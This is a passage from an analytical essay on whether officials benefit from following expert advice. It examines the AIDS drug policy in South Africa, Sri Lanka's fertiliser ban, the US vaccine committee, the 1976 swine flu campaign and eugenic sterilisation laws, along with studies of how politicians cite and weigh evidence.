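Congress has not clearly decided to employ more experts of its own. For the 2026 budget year, House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's funding by about half, but Congress kept it at the previous level. In September 2025 the House announced that it would give thousands of its staff access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. This may help them get through long reports, but a staff member who uses it to understand an AI bill is relying on the product of a company that the bill might regulate.

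The three AI proposals discussed earlier would instead put the expertise in the Commerce Department. One of them envisages evaluators working inside AI companies, who could learn much more about the models than any congressional committee could, and could act on what they learned, as Lieu wanted.

But the Commerce Department answers to the president, and Congress sometimes needs to check what a president's officials tell it. The Energy Department's recent climate report, for example, skipped the usual peer review. A member with no other source would have had to accept that report or reject it on instinct.

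Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office by voting to fund it. The office's old budget was a little under $50 million a year in today's money. It would pay for itself at that price if it improved one $5 billion decision a year by 1%.

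## What happened when officials rejected expert advice, and when they followed it

The third premise of the argument for respecting science is that a representative who respects it benefits from the experts' reliability, while one who dismisses expertise does not. Five well-known decisions help to test this premise. In three, officials rejected what most experts had told them. In the other two, they did what leading experts wanted, and people suffered for it. Presidents and ministers made most of these decisions, but a legislator also has to choose whether to believe her advisers.

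### AIDS drugs in South Africa

By 1999 nearly all scientists accepted that the virus HIV causes AIDS, and the evidence for treating it was very strong. A randomised trial published in 1994 had found that the drug AZT cut transmission from mother to baby by about two-thirds. Later trials found that combinations of drugs kept patients alive much longer.

That year President Thabo Mbeki, under pressure to provide AZT, announced that it was toxic and that his government would not supply it. He then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, he called the drugs an attempt by the West to weaken his country. His government restricted the use of nevirapine, a drug that protects babies and that its maker had offered free for five years. It also obstructed a $72 million grant for one province. A public treatment programme began only in 2004, two years after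 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make nevirapine available.

AZT does have serious side effects, so Mbeki's first objection was relevant. But researchers had measured the side effects along with the benefits, and he gave no good reason to doubt their measurements. His appointment of an advisory panel in 2000 suggested he was willing to inquire, but he gave many of the seats to people who denied that HIV causes AIDS, a view hardly any scientists shared. Cost would have been a better reason for delay, since the drugs were very expensive until about 2000, but it doesn't explain why his government resisted a free drug and a grant.

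In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008), Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues calculated the harm caused by the delay. For each year, they multiplied the number of AIDS deaths reported by UNAIDS, the United Nations AIDS programme, by the difference between the share of patients South Africa could have treated and the share it did treat.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Share treated | Share it could have treated | Lives lost |
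|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

*The shares treated from 2000 to 2002 and in 2004 are upper limits.*

The total is 334,300 lost lives. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that treatment would have given each patient another 6.7 years on average, so a lost life means a death that came nearly seven years early. They separately estimated that about 35,000 babies caught HIV because their mothers did not get nevirapine.

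The estimated toll depends heavily on a judgement about what share of patients South Africa could have treated. Reaching 50% by 2005 seems modest beside the 85% that neighbouring Botswana reached, but Botswana had fewer than two million people, while South Africa had about 5.5 million with HIV. The toll falls to 226,800 if South Africa could have reached only 40%, and rises to 503,300 if it could have reached 70%, about the share Namibia reached.

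The death counts were probably too high as well. In *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, Johnson, May and colleagues (2017) fitted a model to South Africa's registered deaths and found that adult deaths from HIV peaked at 231,000 in 2006. That is 28% below the UNAIDS figure for 2005, though some of the gap may be child deaths, which they did not count. They also found that until 2005 most adults who died of HIV had never been diagnosed, so supplying drugs to clinics would not have been enough to save them. But people have less reason to get tested when there is no treatment.

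The economist Nicoli Nattrass instead compared South Africa with one of its own provinces, the Western Cape, which had defied national policy and provided the drugs earlier. She estimated that the country would have had about 343,000 fewer deaths between 1999 and 2007 if it had kept pace with the province. This estimate may be too high, because the Western Cape was richer than most of the country. But accepting the 40% ceiling and cutting every death count by 28% still leaves about 163,000 early deaths.

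### Sri Lanka's ban on synthetic fertiliser

In April 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced that Sri Lanka would immediately stop importing synthetic fertiliser and pesticides, although his election manifesto had promised a move to organic farming over ten years. The agriculture faculty at the University of Peradeniya, the country's largest group of experts on the subject, advised him to make the change in stages, starting in selected areas, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Overnight conversion to 'exclusively organic agriculture' in Sri Lanka* (2022).

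Others warned him by letter. In May the country's association of agricultural economists predicted massive losses, as the Daily FT's *Sri Lanka Agricultural Economics Association writes to President on Green Socio-Economic Model* (2021) reported. In June a group of 30 scientists and other experts told him that several very important crops would lose between 25% and almost 100% of their yield, but that nutmeg, cloves and a few other crops would hardly be affected, according to the Daily FT's *Inorganic fertiliser ban could harm production with major implications* (2021). Mentioning the less vulnerable crops made their warning more credible, because campaigners trying to frighten a president usually leave such exceptions out.

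The experts also gave figures that anyone could check later. The National Science Foundation of Sri Lanka forecast that a fully organic system would produce 30–35% less rice and 50% less tea, according to *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems* (Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu, 2021).

Rice yields fell by 36% in the next main season, according to official statistics reported in *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025). Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023), in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, used satellite images to estimate a fall of 32%, although farmers had planted as much land as before. So the forecast for rice was very accurate. Tea production fell by only 18%, but the government lifted the ban in November 2021, so we don't know what a permanent ban would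 have done.

The government's official reason for the ban was health. Many people blamed farm chemicals for a kidney disease of unknown cause that was common in some rice-growing districts. Drechsel and colleagues reviewed the research and found that studies with control groups had not confirmed the link, and that no study justified a nationwide ban on every chemical for every crop. They accept that a government may act before it has proof. But precautions can also do harm, and this one reduced the rice harvest by a third.

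The government also badly needed to save foreign currency, and it was spending about $400 million a year on fertiliser. Saving currency was a reasonable aim, but the ban didn't achieve it, because the country had to import rice and animal feed that cost more than the fertiliser would have. In Ghose and colleagues' model, the ban cut fertiliser imports by $11.5 million and farm exports by $137.7 million.

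Their model puts the total harm at 1.5% of income on average, and at 4–8% for farmers. It probably understates the damage in the first season, because its yield losses range from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the crop, far below the measured loss of rice. But it counts the whole rise in fertiliser prices between 2019 and 2022 as an effect of the ban, even though world prices were also rising.

Rajapaksa and his agriculture ministers called their critics paid agents of a "fertiliser mafia", according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation. In October 2021 the agriculture ministry removed Buddhi Marambe, a leading crop scientist, from his government posts after he criticised the ban on agrochemicals (Global Voices, *Sri Lanka sacks agricultural scientist for raising concerns over agro chemical ban*, 2021).

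Even if the critics had been bribed, their main point could be checked without trusting them. A 100-kilogram bag of urea, the most common synthetic fertiliser, holds as much nitrogen as more than two tonnes of good compost. A minister with no training could have asked how much compost the country made and how much its rice needed. Drechsel and colleagues calculated that even several years of investment would not produce enough compost for rice alone.

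Rajapaksa did listen to some people with impressive credentials. One was a children's neurologist who led the doctors' association, and another was a professor of pharmacology, but neither was an expert on growing rice. Most agricultural academics and nearly all the government's own researchers kept quiet, partly because officials feared for their jobs. So anyone who judged expert opinion by public statements would have underestimated the opposition to the ban.

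In April 2022, after the economy collapsed, Rajapaksa admitted the policy was a mistake. Rice yields were still about 14% below their old level in the main season of 2023/24, according to UC Davis, although a shortage of money to buy fertiliser probably explains part of the gap.

### The American vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices is a group of outside experts who tell the CDC which vaccines to recommend. The advice the CDC adopts affects what insurers cover. The committee also decides which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children whose families might not be able to afford them.

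In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. According to Yale Scientific's *When Politics Becomes the New Peer Review*, he cited "conflicts of interest" and "bias in scientific evidence". The article also cites the president of the American Medical Association, who said the committee had guided lifesaving vaccination policy for generations. That is a good record, but it doesn't address whether the members had conflicts of interest.

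A study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that the share of members who reported a conflict of interest fell from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

A conflict of interest can make an expert less reliable, so Kennedy's stated reason was relevant. But it was a reason to remove only the members with conflicts, and 5% of 17 is less than one person. He also applied the standard unevenly. At least two of the first eight people he appointed had served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Merck, a vaccine maker.

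In January 2026 the government changed the childhood vaccine schedule to resemble Denmark's. In March a federal court blocked the new schedule and the appointment of new vaccine advisers. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups had sued, arguing that Kennedy's department broke the law on how agencies make decisions, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The administration appealed, and in October one appeals judge said he couldn't tell what authority the order was based on, as Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported.

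The committee still could not meet this autumn, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). Rochelle Walensky, who ran the CDC under Joe Biden, said that no vaccine policies were moving forward and that the CDC had not discussed its advice on seasonal respiratory vaccines since 2024. The health department is taking nominations for new members until December 31. (The society that publishes IDSA Reporter is one of the groups that sued.)

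This stoppage is the clearest effect so far, and part of it comes from the court order that the critics asked for. Their larger fear, that fewer people will be vaccinated and more will fall ill, is still a prediction. The measles outbreak of more than 1,600 cases that Yale Scientific connects with the dismissals began in January 2025. Two unvaccinated children in Texas had died in it by early April, two months before Kennedy dismissed the committee. His earlier campaigning against vaccines may have made some parents refuse them, but the article doesn't measure this.

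### The swine flu campaign of 1976

The same committee was also involved in a case where officials followed expert advice. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that more than 200 other soldiers had caught it. In March the committee agreed that the country should prepare for an epidemic, and David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended vaccinating everyone. President Gerald Ford accepted the recommendation after meeting a group of experts that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines.

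The epidemic never came. The vaccination campaign began in October and reached more than 40 million people. Officials stopped it in December because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. Researchers compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people and found about one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 in all.

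The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they wrote that specialists had been overconfident in theories built on thin evidence, such as the idea that flu pandemics arrive about every eleven years. They also blamed the officials for not making the experts say how likely an epidemic was, and for not asking why a virus that had killed one soldier out of more than 200 should be as deadly as the one in 1918.

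The most useful question came from Russell Alexander, a committee member, who asked what evidence would justify moving from making the vaccine to giving it. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials had wrongly treated making the vaccine and giving it as one decision, and had made no plans to reconsider.

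Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an epidemic would kill 100,000 people and vaccinating in advance would save half of them. If the chance of an epidemic is 5% in March, the campaign saves 2,500 lives on average, and it would be reckless not to make the vaccine. If by October nobody outside the base has caught the virus and the chance has fallen to 1 in 5,000, the campaign saves 10 lives on average. Officials didn't know in advance about the 400 cases of paralysis, but with a benefit that small they should have worried about even a very rare side effect.

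So Ford was right to take the experts seriously in March, and ordering the vaccine was defensible. The mistake was to continue as planned when months passed without an outbreak. Sabin himself came to favour storing the vaccine.

### Sterilisation laws

In 1907 Indiana passed the first law that let a state sterilise people against their will, and about 30 other states followed. The laws applied mainly to people in institutions whom officials called insane or "feeble-minded". Supporters of *eugenics*, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, included Charles Davenport, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, and David Starr Jordan, a biologist and Stanford's first president. Davenport's Eugenics Record Office, which the Carnegie Institution funded for many years, drew up a model law for states.

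The evidence was poor. Davenport's fieldworkers visited families and decided, often from gossip, which relatives, living or dead, were feeble-minded. Many eugenicists concluded that a single recessive gene caused the condition, which would mean that only people with two copies were affected.

Even if that had been true, sterilisation would have achieved little. Suppose 1% of people are affected. The gene's frequency is 0.1, because 0.1 × 0.1 is 1%, and another 18% of people carry one copy without being affected. If the state sterilises every affected person before they have children, the frequency after *n* generations is 0.1/(1 + 0.1*n*). The affected share falls from 1% to 0.83% in the first generation, and it takes 22 generations, or more than 500 years, to reach 0.1%.

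The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. Ronald Fisher, a statistician who supported eugenics, thought the reduction in the first generation was still worthwhile. Their disagreement was about what the state may do to people, so no calculation could have settled it.

In 1927 the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold Virginia's sterilisation law in the case of a young woman named Carrie Buck. Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office, who had never met her, had given written evidence that she was feeble-minded. One of his colleagues had tested her baby, then a few months old, and testified that the child was below average. The girl later made her school's honour roll. According to counts of the operations, states sterilised more than 60,000 people before the practice died out.

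In 1905, before any of these laws passed, Governor Samuel Pennypacker of Pennsylvania rejected such advice and vetoed a sterilisation bill, mainly because he thought it cruel to experiment on helpless people. He could object on that ground without disputing any finding about heredity.

### What five famous cases can prove

People remember these cases because they ended badly, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose officials make 1,000 important technical decisions. They follow expert advice in 900, of which 5% go badly, and reject it in 100, of which 40% go badly. The result is 45 disasters after following advice and 40 after rejecting it. A historian who collected only the disasters might think following and rejecting advice were about equally dangerous, although in this example rejecting it is eight times as risky.

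A fair comparison of rejecting expert advice with following it would also have to include forgotten decisions, such as rejections that did no harm and the many routine occasions when a regulator took good advice and nothing happened. The Brazilian and Italian studies of mayors avoided this problem by including successes as well as failures, but they recorded mayors' education, not whether mayors took advice.

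What officials could have known when they decided is also a better test of a decision than its result, because a good decision can turn out badly. Mbeki and Rajapaksa fail this test, since Mbeki had the results of randomised trials and Rajapaksa had a forecast for rice that turned out to be nearly exact. Ford passes it for the spring of 1976 but not for the autumn. Kennedy's decision is too recent to judge by its effects on health, but his reason didn't justify dismissing 17 people even on the day he gave it.

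The officials' reasons matter too. Pennypacker rejected a recommendation because of its aims, and Sabin changed his mind about the flu campaign as evidence came in, so neither was dismissing expertise. Rajapaksa did dismiss it, because an unsupported accusation of bribery gave him no reason to think the forecasts were wrong.

So the third premise is false if it means that officials do well whenever they do what scientists want. Legislators who trusted Davenport were misled because he was unreliable on this subject. The premise survives if it means only that an official with no reason to doubt the experts' reliability should expect to do better on a technical question by accepting their findings than by rejecting them. Five cases can't establish this, and the main reason to believe it is that experts are right more often than other people. But the cases do suggest that the advantage is largest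 when experts have tested a claim in ways that could have proved them wrong, as researchers had for AIDS drugs and fertiliser, but not for the inheritance of feeble-mindedness or the timing of flu pandemics.

She also has to keep asking questions after she accepts the advice. Alexander's question is a good first one, and she can ask it without knowing anything about viruses.

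## How politicians use evidence, and how a voter can tell

The fifth premise of the argument for respecting science is that voters can see whether a candidate has this attitude, and that a candidate who shows it on one issue will show it on others. Voters can see how often politicians cite research. In the United States, Democrats cite it more than Republicans do, but this difference is weaker evidence of respect for science than it seems.

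### What the parties cite

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, counted references to scientific papers in 49,345 reports and hearing records from US congressional committees and in 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks that lean left or right. The share of documents that cited at least one paper rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020.

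Documents from congressional committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. Differences between committees don't explain the gap in Congress, because when a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents contained on average 196 more citations to science over the next two years.

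Hearing records are mostly witnesses' statements and submissions, so the count partly reflects the habits of the people a committee invites. But in a preliminary check, Furnas and colleagues found no sign that Republicans relied more on witnesses from outside universities and research. Another possibility is that scientists, most of whom vote Democratic, study the questions Democrats care about, which leaves Republicans with less to cite.

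The researchers also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, officials and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96% at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Complete trust was less common, at 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans. It isn't clearly the better attitude, though. Martin Oyler would have been among the 44% of Democrats who trusted scientists completely, and he agreed with each physicist in turn.

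Two of the study's funders, Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, are progressive groups, which is relevant to a reader following Goldman's advice about interests.

The parties also cite different research. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that only 6.7% of papers with at least two citations in these documents were cited by both sides. The figure would have been about 14% if party had made no difference to who cited what. The 2025 and 2026 studies both found less overlap than chance would produce, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Among papers cited at least twice in congressional documents, the 2025 study gives an overlap of 31% against an expected 59%, while the 2026 study gives 15% against 21%.

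Papers that both sides cite tend to be older and more prominent. Many are about taxes, drug prices or healthcare costs, and few are about the environment, race or gender.

Different priorities explain some of this, but the parties also cite different research on the same subject. The Urban Institute, which leans left, and the Employment Policies Institute, which leans right, each published a document on the minimum wage. Of the 62 papers they cited, only one appeared in both documents. The Urban Institute cited several papers on how the gains and losses are distributed, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only research on jobs. Even if both reported their papers accurately, a legislator who read only one document would have missed evidence she needed.

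Many legislators probably read research from only one political side. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) found that congressional committees draw more on left-leaning think tanks under Democratic control and more on right-leaning ones under Republican control.

### What the parties fund

Two of the same researchers later worked on a study with a result favorable to Republicans. In *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States*, Furnas, Fishman and colleagues (2025) tracked 171 federal science and research accounts from 1980 to 2020. After allowing for the size of the whole budget, they found that each account received about $150 million more a year when Republicans controlled the House and about $100 million more under a Republican president. Control of the Senate made no clear difference.

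Like the military, the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, did better under a Republican House, but the Energy Department did worse.

These results are less solid than the citation counts. The estimates stay about the same size when the researchers adjust for the state of the economy and several other factors, but they are no longer statistically significant. Control of the House also changed only four times in those 40 years, so anything else that affected science budgets in the same periods could distort the comparison. Furnas, Fishman and colleagues call their findings descriptive.

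In *Which Political Party Provides More Funding for Science?* (Kellogg Insight, 2025), Furnas suggested that Democrats spend less on science because they have more social programmes to pay for. He described the cuts that the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress enacted or proposed in 2025 as "a really strong break" from the party's past. A voter who judged today's Republicans by their record up to 2020 would therefore be misled.

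In these decades Democrats referred to scientific findings more often than Republicans did, but Republicans funded the institutions that produce them at least as generously. Referring to research and funding it are both parts of respect for science, but a party can do more of one without doing more of the other, and presumably so can a candidate.

### Why a citation doesn't show what guided a decision

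A legislator who reads the research before taking a position may cite the same papers in a speech as one who takes a position first and then tells an aide to find papers that support it.

The aide will usually succeed if the literature is large. Suppose 200 teams test a job-training scheme that has no effect. By the usual standard, chance alone produces a statistically significant result in about one test in 20, so about ten teams will report an effect, and about five of those will report that the scheme helps. The legislator can then cite five real studies in favour of a useless scheme. A voter would have to know about the other 195 to see the problem.

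A politician can also be guided by research without citing it. Teresa Bohn, the former insurance adjuster who changed her vote on the reactor after questioning witnesses, would have left no citations.

Furnas and colleagues recognise that they cannot tell from their data whether politicians use research strategically or let it shape their decisions. They say citations may show only that politicians expect science to help their arguments. Even so, the gap between the parties may be informative, since a party that expects science to help its arguments probably has supporters who respect science.

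Spending is no better evidence of what guided a decision. In 2019 the government owed about $370 billion on grants and similar awards from the science accounts, and more than $1.5 trillion to contractors. A member of Congress may vote for a research budget because a contractor employs 4,000 people in his district, without reading any of the research it funds.

### Whether evidence changes politicians' minds

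Experiments can test directly what citations can't, because researchers choose the evidence and see how politicians respond. The results seem to conflict.

For *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take a survey, and 954 did. Some saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to say which school performed better.

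| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 | 77% |
| Private school | 47 | 9 | 84% |

*The councillors did not see the last column.*

The private school is better here, although a quick look at the table may suggest the opposite because 107 is much larger than 47. Other councillors saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, so the public school was better. Still others saw the schools labelled only A and B. A parallel experiment used road maintenance companies.

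When the labels were neutral, between 73% and 77% of the politicians got the answer right, and their politics made no difference. When the labels were "public" and "private", 84–98% of the councillors whose views most favoured the correct answer got it right, compared with only 38–61% of those whose views were most opposed to it. Some groups did worse than chance. Danish citizens who took the same test two years later showed a similar bias.

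In another experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues gave politicians one, three or five rows of figures about rehabilitation after injuries, all favoring the same provider. They expected more evidence to reduce the influence of prior attitudes, but it didn't. Five rows seemed to increase that influence when the private provider was better, but there was no clear increase when the public provider was better. So there is fairly good evidence that the extra facts failed to help, but only weak evidence that they backfired.

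Asking politicians to justify their answers didn't help either. Christensen and Moynihan ran a version of the experiment in which people had to write an argument for their answer. Members of the public then relied less on their attitudes, but politicians relied on them more, perhaps because politicians have more practice defending a position than questioning it.

Mayors in Brazil did much better. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) first studied 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors. The officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then buy the result of a real trial with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and on average gave up tickets worth about $36.

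On average, officials who saw a trial's result moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further if the trial was large. They also didn't, on average, favour results that confirmed what they already thought. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

Hjort and colleagues then tested whether research changes policy. At a convention attended by 1,818 mayors, they invited a random group to a 45-minute talk on trials which had found that letters reminding people to pay their taxes work. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities outside the invited group were sending such letters. Attending the talk made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send them. Only 38% of the invited mayors went, so the invitation added about 4 points.

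This is an impressive result for a 45-minute talk, but the policy was unusually easy to adopt because reminder letters are cheap, bring in money, and no party opposes them. Some mayors may also have adopted the letters because the talk reminded them of the option, regardless of what the trials had found.

American officials have responded to evidence on more divisive subjects. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, showed state and local policymakers what experts had found on three disputed policies. The policymakers' views moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

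Daniel Bergan and colleagues describe a similar experiment in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* They showed 232 elected local officials real evidence on rent control, cash assistance, stand-your-ground laws and a method of policing. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme, hardly changed support. The 232 came from a database of more than 15,000 officials, and those who agreed to take part may value evidence more than their colleagues do.

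A much larger study, *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?*, was less encouraging. It reports experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave somewhat less credit to unrepresentative samples and mere correlations, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When a study reported a large effect, they found it equally persuasive whether the study was good or bad. Openness to evidence is therefore of limited use if a politician is this easily persuaded by bad studies.

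### How both sets of results can be true

The Danish councillors had to work out the answer from raw numbers, while the Brazilian and American officials read researchers' conclusions. Someone who glances at the table of schools and sees that 107 is more than 47 may stop there if she likes the answer, but has a reason to work out the percentages if she doesn't. A plainly stated conclusion leaves less room for her preference to affect how she reads the evidence.

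The studies also measured different things. Suppose one councillor thinks there is an 80% chance that private schools do better, and another puts it at 20%. Both read a study that doubles the odds in favour of private schools, so the first goes up to 89% and the second to 33%. Both have changed their estimates by the right amount, but they still disagree about which schools are better. Researchers who measured the change in these estimates would find that both councillors respond to evidence, while researchers who asked only which schools are better would get the same answers as before.

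The Danish experiment may also exaggerate the bias. The councillors were told the figures were fictitious, and their answers had no consequences, so one who supports public schools may have ticked "public school" to express that support rather than because she misread the figures.

Outside experiments, colleagues and legislative procedures affect how a politician uses evidence. *The Democratic Dilemma Among Elites* (2025) found that legislators are no better than the public at learning and reasoning about policy. Yet they seem to have accurate beliefs about a bill by the time they vote on it, which the study attributes to the legislature's procedures. The Niskanen Center describes an experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer in which briefing state legislators on bills changed their behaviour and that of the colleagues who shared their offices.

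Politicians may also believe a finding and still vote against the policy it supports. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) argues that policymakers weigh several aims, so they may pass over the policy with the best evidence if it does badly on something else they value. This is legitimate when the other aim is fairness, but less so when it is the politician's own re-election.

Pereira and Zelizer (2026), in *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, surveyed 3,521 local politicians and found that both a lack of knowledge and political incentives kept them from using evidence. They then ran a trial with 150 politicians in Germany, Switzerland and Britain, giving some a two-hour course on using evidence and the rest a course on citizens' assemblies. The evidence course improved politicians' grasp of statistics and made them willing to pay more for research, but political constraints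 still affected how they used evidence. The researchers registered the trial only after it had ended, so readers can't check whether they chose these outcomes in advance. If the result is right, part of what looks like a lack of respect for science is a lack of training, which is easier to fix.

### Whether respect for science is one trait

The Danish results create a problem for the fifth premise. Politicians of the same kind read the table well when it was about schools A and B, but badly when it was about public and private schools. A voter who had seen one of them answer the neutral question would have overestimated how well she would answer the political one.

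The Danish researchers based their design on a study by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues. Kahan's team gave about 1,100 Americans a table of invented results showing how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a skin cream. As with the schools, the obvious answer was wrong, and people who were good with numbers were more likely to find the right one. Others saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns.

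On guns, liberals and conservatives did better when the right answer suited their side. People who were good with numbers were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited them, compared with about 25 points for people who were bad with numbers. Kahan called this *motivated numeracy*. He attributed it to skilled people using their skill only when the obvious answer displeases them.

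If this were right, knowledge would make politicians more partisan, which would strongly support Crease's view that a representative's knowledge matters less than her attitude. But other researchers have had trouble reproducing it. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues published a large replication with a preplanned analysis and did not find good evidence for motivated numeracy. People still favoured answers that suited their side, but the theory also predicts that this bias grows steadily with skill with numbers, and it did not. A smaller European study about immigration also found the bias but did not find that skilled people were more divided.

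When Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood offered some people a small payment for the right answer in a similar task, the bias shrank. So some of the people who gave the wrong answer had understood the table. This supports the suspicion that some Danish councillors also understood it but answered in favour of their own side. That is not entirely reassuring, because politicians have little financial incentive to read a table correctly in their work either.

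The finding that has held up is that people at every skill level read evidence less fairly when they favor one side. Numeracy doesn't remove this bias, but there is no good evidence that it makes the bias worse.

Psychologists have also tried to measure something closer to respect for science. Jonathan Baron calls this *actively open-minded thinking*, which means looking for reasons one might be wrong and considering them fairly. Researchers usually measure it by asking people whether they agree with certain statements, for example that people should consider evidence against their beliefs.

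In one experiment, people who scored high on this measure gathered more information before answering, which made their answers more accurate. In Tetlock's forecasting tournament, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that high scorers were slightly more accurate across a wide range of questions about world politics. But how often people revised their forecasts predicted their accuracy far better than what they said about their own thinking did. This finding is useful to a voter because every candidate will agree that people should consider evidence against their beliefs.

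The forecasters answered questions about dozens of countries, so something about how they thought carried over from one subject to another. But most of them had no side in most of those questions. On climate change, where Americans do take sides, Kahan and a colleague found that liberals and conservatives who scored high for open-mindedness disagreed with each other more than those who scored low.

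So the fifth premise is partly true. Some people are generally better at inquiring before they decide, but politicians do this least reliably on the issues their supporters care about most. It is not unusual for a politician to follow the evidence on one issue and not on another, as Dennis Kucinich did when he accepted climate science but wanted warnings on mobile phones.

### What a voter can check

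Crease wanted voters to ask whether a candidate inquires first, or decides first and then picks the facts that fit. Voters can look for behaviour that is much more common among people who inquire first, since they can't observe a candidate's thinking directly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all candidates inquire first, and that 95% of them accept findings that suit their party, compared with 90% of the others. A voter who sees a candidate accept such a finding should raise the estimated chance that the candidate inquires first from 50% to only 51%. But suppose 60% of those who inquire first publicly accept some finding that hurts their party, compared with 15% of the others. Seeing a candidate do that would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. Seeing the same candidate do it again on an unrelated issue would raise the estimate to about 94%.

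A voter therefore learns almost nothing from a Democrat who accepts climate science or a Republican who cites the costs of regulation. She learns more from a Democrat who tells environmental campaigners that nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity, or a Republican who tells oil workers that oil is warming the planet.

Candidates can fake this sign by conceding a point that no longer matters to their supporters, or by conceding it only where supporters won't hear. If candidates who decide before looking at the evidence learned to make such concessions 45% of the time, seeing one would raise the chance that a candidate looks at the evidence first only from 50% to 57%. A voter should check whether the candidate has made the concession to her own side, and whether she has ever voted as if she believed it.

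A voter or journalist can also ask what would change the candidate's mind. A good answer names a result that somebody could get soon enough to matter, such as "I'll stop supporting the reading scheme if scores haven't risen in three years." A candidate who is faking will ask for evidence that nobody could provide, as the CDC does when it complains that studies have not ruled out every possible link between vaccines and autism.

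Some honest candidates will say that no evidence would change their mind, because their position depends on their aims. Governor Pennypacker, for example, did not need to name a discovery about heredity that would make him sign a sterilisation bill. A candidate in his position should say that her objection is moral rather than pretend it is scientific.

This question may also work better than asking candidates to justify their views, which made the Danish politicians rely more on their attitudes. But the Danish experiment didn't test the question, and an experienced politician may answer any question with a speech.

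The forecasting research suggests that revising a position is a particularly good sign. A voter can judge what prompted the revision by comparing dates. If a senator changes her mind a month after a large trial's results are published, the trial may have persuaded her. If she changes it a month after a poll, or after her party's leader does, and then cites a six-year-old trial, the trial probably didn't persuade her. Opponents will call any revision a flip-flop, so a voter who wants politicians to follow evidence has to avoid punishing them for doing it. An unchanged position isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the politician may have been right from the start.

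Finally, a candidate can support independent evaluation, especially of programmes she created herself. She can easily fake this by choosing friendly evaluators, keeping the report private, or ordering a study to delay a decision, as the tobacco industry often did. So a voter should find out who chose the evaluators and whether they had to publish whatever they found.

A voter can learn more from how a politician responds to a bad result than from what she promises beforehand. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* describes a large trial which found that a widely used programme didn't work. Policymakers who learned of the result accepted it and thought less of the programme, but they also became less keen on experiments.

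### Two records

Tom Harkin, a Democratic senator from Iowa, did more than almost anyone to make the US government test alternative medicine. He believed that bee pollen had cured his allergies. In the early 1990s he helped set up an office for alternative medicine at the National Institutes of Health, and in 1998 Congress, with his support, made it a full research centre. He was also one of the main backers of doubling the institutes' whole budget. Few members of Congress have a better record of supporting the institutions that produce scientific findings.

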